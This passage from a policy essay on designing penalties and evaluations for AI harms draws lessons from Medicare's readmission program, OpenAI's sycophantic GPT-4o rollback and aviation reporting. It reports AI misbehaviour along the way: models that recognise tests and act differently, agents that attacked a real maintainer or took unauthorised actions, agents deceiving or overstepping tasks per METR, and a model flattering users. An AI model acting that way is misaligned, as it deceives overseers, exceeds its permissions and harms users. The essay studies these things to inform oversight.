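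Developers have begun to look for test recognition inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for a later model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's measure indicated that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the model privately treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the choices changed, which leaves readers unsure how much to adjust the safety results.

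A penalty tied to the attack rate would reward both newer models in the invented example equally. It could also make recognition more common if developers responded by training their models on many scenarios that resembled the test.

### Getting worse where nobody tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and acknowledges that this could be a risk to mental health. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

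Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, among other things. The company also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests were mostly for direct harm by people with bad intentions. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether a model could launch measured it.

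Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the positive numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

The likely cause was a change in what OpenAI rewarded during training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

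OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend it monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the numbers looked good.

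The episode shows how effort diversion can occur inside a single model, though it is not evidence about penalties, because no regulator had set a target. Managers who move a hospital's stroke nurse to heart failure know that stroke patients will get less care, but OpenAI's staff did not know that they had traded honesty for approval, because changing what they rewarded altered behaviour that nobody was measuring. A penalty on a few safety scores would give developers a reason to make more changes of this kind, and the side effects might be harder to spot than flattery, which millions of users could see.

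The case also suggests that a second score helps only if it can detect what is lost by improving the first. OpenAI had many measures, but users' approval could not act as a balancing measure for sycophancy because flattery tends to raise approval. The cap on refusals in China's chatbot standard is a better choice because the refusal rate measures the likely loss directly.

### Do scores predict behaviour in use?

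The AISI incident allows a rough comparison between a test and live behaviour, and the two models involved ranked in the same order in both. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 had an attack rate of 60 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 7 percent.

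This is weaker support for benchmarks than it looks, because AISI modelled the simulation on the incident. The test reproduced a known failure rather than predicting one. The rates also differ. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of the live runs, and that figure includes milder actions than delivering malicious code. The difference may be partly because every simulated challenge began with a record of failed attempts, which left the model with fewer legitimate options. A regulator could not have used the 60 percent to estimate how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use, where its safeguards would also be on.

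Tests that ask a model what it would do, or whether an action is acceptable, look even less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on in the replay. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more likely the model was to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But its behaviour did not change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

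Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt someone. The gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. A benchmark made up of such questions could give a high score to a model that answers correctly but doesn't act on its answers. However, AISI's results all come from cybersecurity exercises, so the gap may be narrower in other settings, such as when a chatbot only has to answer a medical question.

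In its report on the four companies, METR put little weight on benchmarks that measure how inclined a model is to misbehave, and relied more on other evidence, including what agents had done on real work. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents overstepped their task, deceived the people they worked for, or both. METR (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the job or appear to, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR's low opinion of these benchmarks is the judgement of experienced testers rather than a measurement of how badly the scores predict behaviour.

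More realistic tests should better predict how models behave in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. A model that can't tell the difference has no basis for behaving better in the test. Testers would have to keep improving such scenarios as models improve, and AISI warns that models may still notice a test and alter their behaviour.

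For now, a bad score is usually more informative than a good one. Mythos 5's score of 60 percent was a serious warning because the model rarely suspected it was being tested, so it had little reason to behave differently outside the test. Opus 5.5's score of zero might mean that Anthropic fixed the problem or that the model noticed the test. A regulator would have better grounds for delaying a release because of a score like Mythos 5's than for skipping later checks because of one like Opus 5.5's.

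## Designing a rule that resists hidden harm

Incident counts and benchmark scores have different flaws, but a company can improve either one in whatever way is easiest, even if that way causes harm. The people drafting a rule can make the harmful ways harder, starting with their choice of what to measure.

### Adding measures that pull the other way

MedPAC's *Applying the Commission's principles for measuring quality* (2018) proposed merging Medicare's hospital programs, including HRRP, into one that would give equal weight to readmissions, deaths, Medicare's spending per patient and patients' overall rating of the hospital. Deaths would count whether they happened in hospital or in the 30 days after discharge. The readmission and death measures would cover all conditions, so a hospital would have less to gain by moving a nurse from stroke patients to heart failure patients. Each hospital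 would also know its targets in advance instead of trying to beat a moving average.

MedPAC proposed its plan because it complained that the existing programs overlapped, graded hospitals against one another, and used single-condition measures that vary too much by chance. It was not responding to hidden deaths, since it maintains that HRRP had no net adverse effect on mortality. MedPAC's *Redesigning Medicare's hospital quality incentive programs* (2019) added infections that patients catch in hospital as a fifth measure, and all 17 commissioners backed the revised plan. The plan needs an act of Congress, and in July 2026 CMS was still running HRRP as a separate program.

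The revised plan converts each result into points. Part of the scale shows what a death would cost a hospital.

| Points | Readmission rate | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 14% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 12% | 7% |

Suppose a hospital cuts its readmission rate from 17 to 14 percent while its death rate rises from 8.5 to 10.5 percent. It gains two points for readmissions and loses two for deaths, so its total score stays the same with three fewer readmissions and two more deaths per 100 patients. At that rate, turning away a returning patient would raise the hospital's score on these two measures unless doing so increased the patient's risk of dying by about 67 percentage points or more.

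Doctors have much better reasons than points to admit a patient in danger. But the arithmetic shows that equal weights do not assign a sensible number of points to each event. MedPAC stretched each scale over almost the whole range of hospitals' past results, so the number of points lost for a death depends on how widely death rates vary among hospitals. MedPAC notes that small changes in the weights would barely alter hospitals' rankings. That is reassuring about which hospitals would win and lose, but the weights still determine how many points a hospital gains from each decision.

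A drafter could make deaths count for more. One death would have to weigh as much as 50 readmissions to remove a hospital's incentive to refuse readmission when refusing adds 2 percentage points or more to a patient's risk of dying. But deaths depend partly on chance. At a hospital with 1,000 patients a year and an average death rate of 8 percent, chance typically moves the total by about nine deaths either way. Nine deaths would weigh as much as 450 readmissions, about three times as many as such a hospital has in a year, so the penalty would depend mostly on chance.

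Another option is a single, broader indicator. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) points out that HRRP still ignores returns that end in the emergency department or under observation. Medicare's measure of excess days in acute care counts these returns, but hospitals only have to report data for it. MedPAC also tested *home and community days*, which subtracts from 365 the days in a year that a person spends in places such as hospitals, nursing facilities and emergency departments, and any days after death. The next table applies simplified versions of these measures to the 30 days after discharge, counting an emergency visit as one day.

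| What happens to the patient | Readmissions | Days in acute care | Days alive and at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns on day 12, spends four days as an inpatient, recovers | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| Returns on day 12, spends two days under observation, recovers | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Returns on day 12, goes home from the emergency department, dies on day 15 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

Counting all days in acute care reduces the reward for relabelling a stay, but the patient who dies still scores best of the three who returned. That death counts as the worst outcome only in the last column.

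The last measure also has problems. People aged 65 and over averaged 351 days at home in 2015, and the best and worst local areas differed by only three days after risk adjustment, so MedPAC doubted that the measure was useful for comparing areas. A plain count also treats a day in hospital the same as a day after death, so someone would have to decide how to weight them.

### What a penalty on side harm does

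The earlier model of a driverless taxi company shows how large a second penalty has to be. The company saves *p* for each unit by which its incident reports fall, whether through real effort *a* or gaming *g*. A low *c* means that gaming is easy, and each unit of gaming does harm *k*. Suppose the regulator can measure that harm and charges *s* for each unit of it. The company now maximizes

**p(a + g) − a²/2 − cg²/2 − skg**

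Real effort stays at *p*, but gaming falls from *p/c* to

**g = (p − sk)/c**

and stops altogether once *s* reaches *p/k*. With *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 1, the results are as follows.

| Charge for side harm (*s*) | Gaming, if very harmful (*k* = 1) | True benefit | Gaming, if mildly harmful (*k* = 0.2) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.68 |

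A charge of 1 ends the very harmful gaming but not most of the mild kind. This is useful because the regulator does not have to list the forbidden tricks or know in advance how harmful each one is.

The second measure does have to detect the harm. If it detects only half, the company behaves as if the charge were half as large, so *s* must double. If it misses the harm entirely, as user ratings missed flattery at OpenAI, it has no effect, however large the charge. A drafter can look for the right measure by asking who would be harmed by each easy way of improving the main number, and where that harm would be recorded.

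### Data that only the company can supply

Some of the most relevant numbers come from the organisation that would pay the penalty. MedPAC has argued both for and against basing penalties on such numbers.

In June 2018, MedPAC wanted to keep hospital infection rates out of the payment formula because hospitals report them themselves and some do so more thoroughly than others. Anecdotal reports described doctors testing patients without symptoms so that they could record an infection as present on arrival, although federal agencies had found no evidence that this was common. Similarly, hospitals with high rates of blood clots after surgery were often the ones that screened most carefully. MedPAC proposed making accurate infection reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare. The government would publish the rates and investigate hospitals where they were high.

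Nine months later, MedPAC put infections back into the formula. It still had doubts about the data but thought it was important to tie payments to infection rates, and it asked the agencies to improve their checks of the reports.

The 2018 position looks safer for most AI incidents. An inspector can compare a hospital's reports with its laboratory results and patient records, but a chatbot developer may hold the only record that anything happened. However, the 2018 plan investigates only high rates, so careful reporters attract more scrutiny than careless ones. An AI rule should also require investigation of unusually low rates.

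### Protecting people who report

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare incident reporting in nine US industries, including dams and pesticides. They distinguish systems meant to help an industry learn from those meant to hold companies to account, and suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and pilots, but NASA, which has no power over either, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can tell NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report.

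The pilot also gets limited immunity. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and airlines must report serious accidents through other channels.

The system has received over two million reports since 1975, and some described hazards that no other source had revealed. The number of reports shows that people use the system, but it does not measure how many accidents the system prevented. Such reports are valuable because near misses are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite one estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

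American railways copied the arrangement, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Neutral administration and confidentiality are therefore not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part than railways were, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Aviation's regulators also had help from trade unions, and there are hardly any in AI.

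Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examined 11 US reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Three of these systems combine duties and protections in different ways.

| System | Who must report | Who may report | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | Manufacturers | Doctors and patients | Doctors who report voluntarily are shielded from civil liability |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nobody | Pilots and other aviation workers | Shield from civil liability and from FAA enforcement |
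| California data breaches | Companies whose breaches affect Californians | Not applicable | None |

One proposal is to require AI developers to report a short list of severe events and invite everyone else to report the rest. A developer that reported promptly and openly would not be punished unless it had been wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct.

Immunity for a company would go well beyond aviation's, which protects individuals who made a mistake. It might also remove the company's reason to prevent the incident. A narrower rule could protect an engineer who reports a near miss, bar the regulator from using that report against the company, and still make the company pay for serious harm. The regulator would need to be able to act on other evidence, because otherwise a company could avoid penalties for a known problem by reporting it first.

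### Making concealment unprofitable

Once a rule charges for serious incidents, silence saves money unless the authorities may find out. If only the penalties matter, concealment stops paying when

**chance of detection × fine for concealment > penalty avoided**

If the penalty is $100,000 per reported incident, the fine for hiding one has to be much larger unless detection is nearly certain, and larger still if reporting brings other costs. The last column is based on an assumed $5 million cost to the developer from lawsuits and lost customers.

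| Chance of detection | Fine needed to outweigh the penalty alone | Fine needed to outweigh the penalty and other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $510 million |
| 5% | $2 million | $102 million |
| 20% | $500,000 | $25.5 million |
| 50% | $200,000 | $10.2 million |

The calculation leaves out the scandal that would follow discovery, which would also discourage concealment. Even so, relying on large fines alone to make up for weak detection is expensive. Protecting reports from use in lawsuits reduces the other costs. If those costs fell from $5 million to $500,000, the fine needed at a 5 percent chance of detection would drop from $102 million to $12 million. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

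Random audits raise the chance of detection, especially for companies that conceal a lot. Suppose a developer hides 120 incidents among 10 million conversations, which saves it $12 million. An auditor who reads a random 1 percent has only a 1 percent chance of seeing any particular incident. But the chance of seeing at least one of them is

**1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%**

If finding one hidden incident leads to a full search and a fine for the whole practice, that fine has to exceed only about $17 million. A developer that hid a single incident would probably still escape a fine.

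The auditor also has to recognise an incident when reading about it. A conversation where a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine may look harmless to an auditor who does not know that the user later went to hospital. Audits should therefore start from complaints, insurance claims and other outside records, as well as from random samples.

Data breach laws offer evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm. According to Wei and Heim, a 2023 study by Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but they come from consumers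 rather than the companies that must report.

Vague wording also makes it easier for companies to withhold information. When US rules didn't make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled cars for the same problems investigators had identified.

A fine for concealment does not cover incidents a company never noticed, and Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. The rule therefore has to specify what a company must monitor and how long it must keep the data. The penalty should also be lighter for a late but voluntary correction than for a lie, or companies that find old mistakes will have little reason to report them.

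### Inspecting what the indicators leave out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses indicators to decide where to inspect more closely. Plant operators report them every quarter, and the NRC grades each result green, white, yellow or red. It responds to a bad grade mainly with more inspections rather than a fine. Inspectors based at each plant check that the numbers are accurate, examine areas that no indicator covers, and assess how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems.

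One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. The grade changes from green to white if there are more than three. Frequent shutdowns can indicate poor maintenance, but shutting down is also right when an operator suspects danger. The NRC has had to consider whether counting these shutdowns might make an operator hesitate to shut down.

AI rules could easily create the same problem. OpenAI limited the damage from its flattering GPT-4o update by withdrawing it, and a driverless car should pull over when its sensors are failing. A rule that penalised withdrawals or unplanned stops would discourage these safe responses. A drafter could instead count the underlying faults, or use the number of withdrawals or stops only to trigger an inspection, in which someone can ask why they happened. The second approach lowers *p* in the model, which reduces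 both gaming and real effort.

Inspection has failed too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had inspectors on site and had considered the plant a good performer. Inspections also cost far more than collecting numbers, and few people outside frontier AI companies know enough to inspect one.

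### Secret tests and outside testers

For benchmark scores, the equivalent of an unannounced inspection is a test the developer has not seen. Keeping the tasks secret prevents the developer from training a model on them, and replacing them regularly limits the damage if they leak. The tester should also choose which version to test, and it should be the one the public will use. This stops the developer from submitting whichever of 20 versions happened to score highest.

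Replacing tasks makes scores harder to compare over time, but testing a stored older model on both the old and new tasks can help. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests and the tester replaces 200 of them each year. A new model refuses 92 percent of the old requests but only 84 percent of the new ones. The new requests may be harder, or the developer may have trained on the old ones. The tester then gives both sets to a model that predates the benchmark, and that model refuses 80 percent of each. The new requests are therefore probably no harder, and the new model's score on the old ones is probably inflated.

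Secret tests are difficult to challenge, which matters if failing one can keep a product off the market. Publishing each year's retired tasks would let developers and researchers check their quality, and an independent panel could review disputed marks on tasks still in use. Developers can also record secret tasks sent to a model on their servers, so the tester needs a separate copy of the model or enforceable limits on what the developer keeps. Even if the tasks stay secret, a model may recognise that it is being tested, so the tester should compare the test results with samples of the model's ordinary use.

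Outsiders with access to a company's internal work can also look beyond the tests. METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for example, relied partly on what agents had done on real tasks.

A company that admits evaluators may want to limit what they see and publish. These limits can be reasonable, for example to protect trade secrets or give the company time to fix a security flaw, but they could also hide the fact that matters most to a regulator. A statute could let companies redact the public version of a report while requiring evaluators to send the full version to the regulator. It could also let the regulator decide what the evaluators examine, since they cannot report on a project they never see.

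Evaluators who need a company's permission for access are in a weaker position than government inspectors with legal powers. If a penalty depended on the evaluators' findings, companies might negotiate narrower evaluations and staff might speak less freely to the evaluators. The law would have to guarantee evaluators access before tying penalties to their findings.

### Alternatives to penalising a number

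In the model, any penalty on the indicator alone does net harm when *k* exceeds *c*. If a regulator in that position cannot make gaming harder or less harmful, it should not tie money to the indicator's value, but it can still require companies to report it. Medicare withholds a quarter of the annual payment increase from hospitals that fail to submit quality data, whatever their results, and according to MedPAC, virtually all of them comply. But a reporting rule gives companies little financial reason to improve. Publishing the results would add some pressure, though the surgeon report cards showed that publicity can distort behaviour even without a fine.

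A rule could instead require particular processes, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. An inspector can check whether a company ran the test, and the company is not penalized for bad luck. But doing the required work may not reduce harm. MedPAC found that many of the clinical processes Medicare measured were at best weakly correlated with patients' outcomes, and that rewarding them could encourage hospitals to overuse the measured services. A hospital could satisfy a rule requiring follow-up calls by asking every patient one useless question. AI methods also go out of date quickly. Process requirements are easiest to justify where the regulator needs the process itself, as with keeping logs or admitting auditors.

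*The Economics of Regulating AI*, by the Harvard economist Roland Fryer, starts from the fact that regulators often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour. Fryer proposes offering companies a menu of obligations, so that their choices reveal what they know about their own risks. A company could open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or it could keep its secrets but would be liable for all the harm it caused, even if it had been careful.

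Suppose a safe company causes $4 million of harm a year and a risky one causes $20 million. The audited track costs $1 million. Only the risky company has a hidden hazard, and it pays a $50 million penalty if the auditor finds it.

| | Expected cost, audited track | Expected cost, liability track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | $1 million | $4 million |
| Risky company, if the auditor finds 80% of hazards | $41 million | $20 million |
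| Risky company, if the auditor finds 30% of hazards | $16 million | $20 million |

With a good auditor, the safe company chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, as the regulator wants. If the auditor finds less than 38 percent of hazards, both choose the audit, and the risky company also gets the lighter rules. The liability track has a similar weakness, because a company pays for all the harm it causes only if victims can trace the harm to it and it has enough money. Some start-ups also don't know how risky their systems are, so their choice would reveal little.

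Fryer's evidence that current rules do harm comes from working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms for fear of lawsuits, even though the algorithms had chosen more on merit than people did. The article gives no figures. The menu is promising but still needs competent auditors and harm that can be traced, so it would complement the other repairs rather than replace them.

### A sample clause, before and after repair

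Driverless taxis are a good subject for a sample clause because serious crashes are hard to hide and the distance driven is known. A legislator in a hurry might write:

> An operator of driverless taxis shall pay $100,000 for each injury that it reports to the authority.

This rule charges operators for reporting, so an operator can avoid paying by not reporting. An operator that doubles its fleet can also pay more even if its cars become safer. A corrected version might read as follows, with invented numbers.

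1. An operator shall pay 1 percent of its yearly fares for each serious injury per million miles driven with a passenger. Every serious injury in a collision involving its cars counts, whoever caused the collision and however the authority learns of it.
2. An operator shall pay a further charge for the time its cars spend blocking traffic. The authority shall investigate if an operator sharply reduces service to a neighbourhood or a group of passengers.
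3. An operator shall report a serious injury within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it occurred, and may correct the report later. It shall keep the sensor records of every trip for three years.
4. Anyone may report a near miss in confidence to a safety body that has no power to punish. The authority shall not use the report against the person or the operator, except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing, but may act on evidence from other sources.
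5. An operator that knowingly conceals a serious injury shall pay $10 million. One that corrects an honest mistake before an auditor finds it shall pay only the ordinary charge.
6. The authority shall appoint auditors to compare random trips from every operator with police, hospital and insurance records. They shall examine unusually low injury rates as well as high ones.
7. If the authority changes a definition, operators shall report under both the old and new definitions for a year.

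For example, an operator with $100 million in fares, 20 million miles with passengers and 10 serious injuries has a rate of 0.5 injuries per million miles, so it pays 0.5 percent of its fares, or $500,000. Each injury adds $50,000. The penalty has no threshold that the operator could stay just below, and it doesn't depend on how rivals perform. The operator cannot lower its rate by sending empty cars round quiet streets at night, because the rate includes only miles driven with a passenger.

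Suppose concealing one injury would save the $50,000 charge and $500,000 in legal costs and lost customers. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected fine is $1 million, which exceeds the $550,000 saved, so reporting is cheaper. The original clause had no fine for concealment.

The second paragraph deals with a likely side effect. An engineer could reduce collisions by making the cars stop whenever they are unsure, which might leave an ambulance stuck behind one. The operator could also stop serving crowded streets or passengers who are slow to board. The charge for blocking traffic covers the stopped cars, but the withdrawal of service needs an investigation, because the operator may have a good safety reason to avoid a particular street.

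The repaired clause has two drawbacks. The operator pays for some crashes it could not have prevented, because letting it dispute fault would give it another way to lower the count. With only 10 injuries a year, the amount it pays will also vary by chance.

To adapt the rule for a chatbot, a drafter should remove the rule's first paragraph, since nobody has a reliable count of the people a chatbot has harmed. The drafter would also remove the traffic charge, perhaps replacing it with a measure of wrongly refused requests, and have auditors read conversations instead of comparing trips. The reporting duty, the confidential channel and the fine for concealment could stay much as they are.

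## Planning the evaluation before penalties begin

Even a carefully drafted clause may cause unforeseen harm, so a regulator should decide how to look for that harm before it collects the first penalty. Medicare did not do this for HRRP, and 14 years after the first penalties, researchers still disagree about the program's effects.

### Why HRRP was hard to judge

HRRP reached nearly every hospital at once. Ziedan and Kaestner count 3,128 hospitals that CMS assessed for the first round of penalties, of which it penalized 2,241. The other 887 are a flawed comparison group because they faced the same threat the following year and so also had a reason to change. Readmission rates at penalized and unpenalized hospitals had also been moving apart since 2008, two years before the law, which makes it hard to attribute later differences to the penalties.

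Medicare's data changed in the same years, most visibly with the longer claim form of January 2011. Researchers also didn't choose which deaths to count until afterwards. Gupta notes on Penn LDI's blog that nearly half of heart attack deaths within 30 days happen in hospital, so a study that starts counting at discharge misses them.

The risk was known in advance. MedPAC's 2008 report had a section on "undesirable responses" to a readmission penalty, according to an opinion piece from PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Nobody tested the penalty on a few hospitals before Congress applied it nationwide.

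Researchers on opposite sides of the dispute over deaths draw much the same lesson. In *The hospital readmissions reduction program*, Wadhera, Yeh and Joynt Maddox (2019) blame the lack of a control group and want a proper evaluation of any change to the program. In *Evaluating the impact of incentives to reduce readmission rates in the US*, Khera (2020) suggests randomizing the introduction of such policies in future.

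### A lottery for joint replacements

Medicare has done this at least once. From April 2016 to December 2024, it ran the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement model, which held hospitals responsible for the cost of a hip or knee replacement and of care in the 90 days after discharge. A hospital that spent less than a target price could earn a bonus if its quality was good enough. From the second year, a hospital that spent more could owe Medicare money. The obvious dangers were that hospitals would skimp on rehabilitation or avoid frail patients.

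CMS chose 75 of 196 metropolitan areas by lottery for a bundled payment program for joint replacements. Eligible hospitals in those areas had to take part, and the other 121 areas served as controls. Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018) studied the program's first year in *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*, following a plan they had written before they obtained the results.

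In the control areas, 33.7 percent of patients went from hospital to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The share was 2.9 percentage points lower under the new model. Medicare spent $453 less per patient, or about 2 percent, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, and the bonuses appeared to cancel it out. The complication rate was 1.2 percent in the control areas and almost the same under the model, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.2 points. Earlier studies of hospitals that had volunteered for similar schemes found larger savings on joint replacements, of 4 to 21 percent, perhaps because hospitals that expect to save money are more likely to volunteer.

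The Lewin Group's *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* (2023), the official evaluation of the first five years, found that payments per patient fell by 4.9 percent relative to the control group. Complications after planned operations also fell, while deaths and readmissions did not change. After bonuses, Medicare's result at the hospitals required to take part was somewhere between a loss of $155 million and a saving of $108 million.

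CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025), which covers the model's sixth and seventh years, again shows the value of a control group. Hospitals in the model had cut readmissions and complications by more than 10 percent since the years before it began, but so had the control hospitals. Without that comparison, CMS might have credited the model with the improvement.

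The evaluators also looked for several kinds of hidden harm.

| Possible hidden harm | What the Lewin Group found after five years |
|---|---|
| Hospitals put off care until after day 90 | No sign of it |
| Hospitals choose healthier patients | Patients having the commonest planned operations became less complex than in the control group |
| Patients with hip fractures recover less well | An early survey raised concern; a later one found similar recovery but less satisfaction with how hospitals managed care |
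| Black patients get fewer operations | Their operation rate went from 42 to 45 percent below that of white patients, a significantly larger widening than in the control group |

A complication rate could not have revealed the last problem, because a patient who never has the operation cannot have a complication from it.

After the lottery, CMS removed eight of the chosen areas without removing matching controls, and in 2018 it made participation voluntary in 33 of the remaining 67. Hospitals that opted in cost Medicare over 11 times as much per patient as those that had to take part, probably because they stayed in when doing so was profitable.

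In July 2026, CMS announced that the model would return in January 2028 for most hospitals nationwide and said it had saved more than $100 million (CMS, 2026). The 2025 evaluation estimated savings of $112.7 million for the sixth and seventh years alone. Subtracting the estimated losses from the first five years, including those from hospitals that opted in, would eliminate most of those savings. An evaluation plan should therefore fix the period it covers, and a statute should prevent officials from changing the groups after the draw.

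### Six steps before the first penalty

The model rewarded lower spending, so its results do not show that a penalty on AI incidents would be safe. But a regulator could copy the method. The steps for the driverless taxi clause in the previous section might look like this.

1. **List the possible hidden harms and where each would show up.** Cars might block ambulances, which dispatchers record. For HRRP, Khera reasoned that if hospitals were holding patients off until the penalty window closed, readmissions should jump on day 31. Researchers found no jump.
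2. **Fix the definitions.** The regulator publishes which injuries count, over what period, and which comparison will decide the matter.
3. **Collect a baseline from before the announcement.** Finkelstein and colleagues left out 2015 because CMS named the chosen areas that July and hospitals might have reacted early. Legislatures debate bills in public, so the regulator may need trip records from before the bill appeared.
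4. **Freeze the recording rules, or run old and new together.** If operators file 50 reports under the old definition and 35 under the new one in the same months, the regulator can multiply earlier counts by 0.7 to get a rough comparison.
5. **Stagger the start by lottery.** The penalty could begin in ten cities one year and ten more the next.
6. **Decide what result will suspend the penalty.** The regulator should do this while nobody knows whom the result will embarrass.

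### How much data it takes

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a common harm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

**15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

where *p* is the usual rate and *d* is the change to detect. The 15.7 comes from the chosen power and false alarm rate. To detect a rise in mortality from 8 to 8.4 percent, *p* is 0.08 and *d* is 0.004, so each group needs about 72,000 patients.

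Detecting a rise half as large, 0.2 points, would take four times as many stays, or about 290,000 per group. Medicare paid for roughly 320,000 heart failure stays a year, so randomly assigning half the hospitals to each group would have put about 160,000 stays a year in each. Allowing for some lasting differences between hospitals, evaluators could have detected the larger rise within about six months and the smaller one in two or three years. This might have settled the argument over heart failure deaths by 2015.

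A randomized evaluation with too few patients can't show much about whether a policy works. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure* (DeVore, Bosworth and Granger, 2022) describes a trial that randomly gave some of 161 US hospitals extra help with heart failure care but included only about 5,600 patients. Over a third of patients in each group died or returned to hospital with heart failure. The result was compatible with anything from a 19 percent reduction in that risk to a 5 percent increase.

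AI harms may be far rarer. Suppose that a chatbot gives advice that injures someone once per million sessions, and the regulator wants to know whether a penalty has doubled that rate. For rare events, the number of sessions needed in each group is about

**7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²**

At rates of one and two injuries per million sessions, each group needs about 23.5 million sessions, and the regulator would expect 24 injuries in one group and 47 in the other. A popular chatbot could supply that many sessions within days, but a specialist medical tool might never do so. The calculation assumes that somebody notices every injury. If people notice only one in ten, each group needs 235 million sessions.

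A company may instead point to a clean record. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no incident in *N* sessions is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is 3. No incident in *N* sessions therefore still allows a rate of up to about

**3 ÷ N**

Even if a million sessions pass without an injury, the true rate could still be three per million, which is higher than the doubled rate in the example. Likewise, a model that passes all 300 tasks in a safety benchmark might still fail 1 percent of similar tasks.

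### When to suspend the penalty

A regulator can use the mortality calculation to set a rule. Suppose it will not tolerate a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the death rate. With 72,000 patients in each group, the estimated difference in death rates has a margin of error of about 0.28 points.

| Estimated rise in deaths | 95 percent range | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −0.28 to +0.28 | Extend the penalty to more hospitals |
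| 0.2 points | −0.08 to +0.48 | Keep the penalty where it is and collect more data |
| 0.4 points | +0.12 to +0.68 | Suspend the penalty |

The middle row matters most. Its 0.2-point increase would not be statistically significant, so supporters of the penalty could say the study had found no harm, but the data would still be consistent with an increase that the regulator had called intolerable.

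If the regulator tests ten unrelated harms at the 5 percent level, it has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck. It should therefore name two or three serious harms that can suspend the penalty, and investigate changes in the others.

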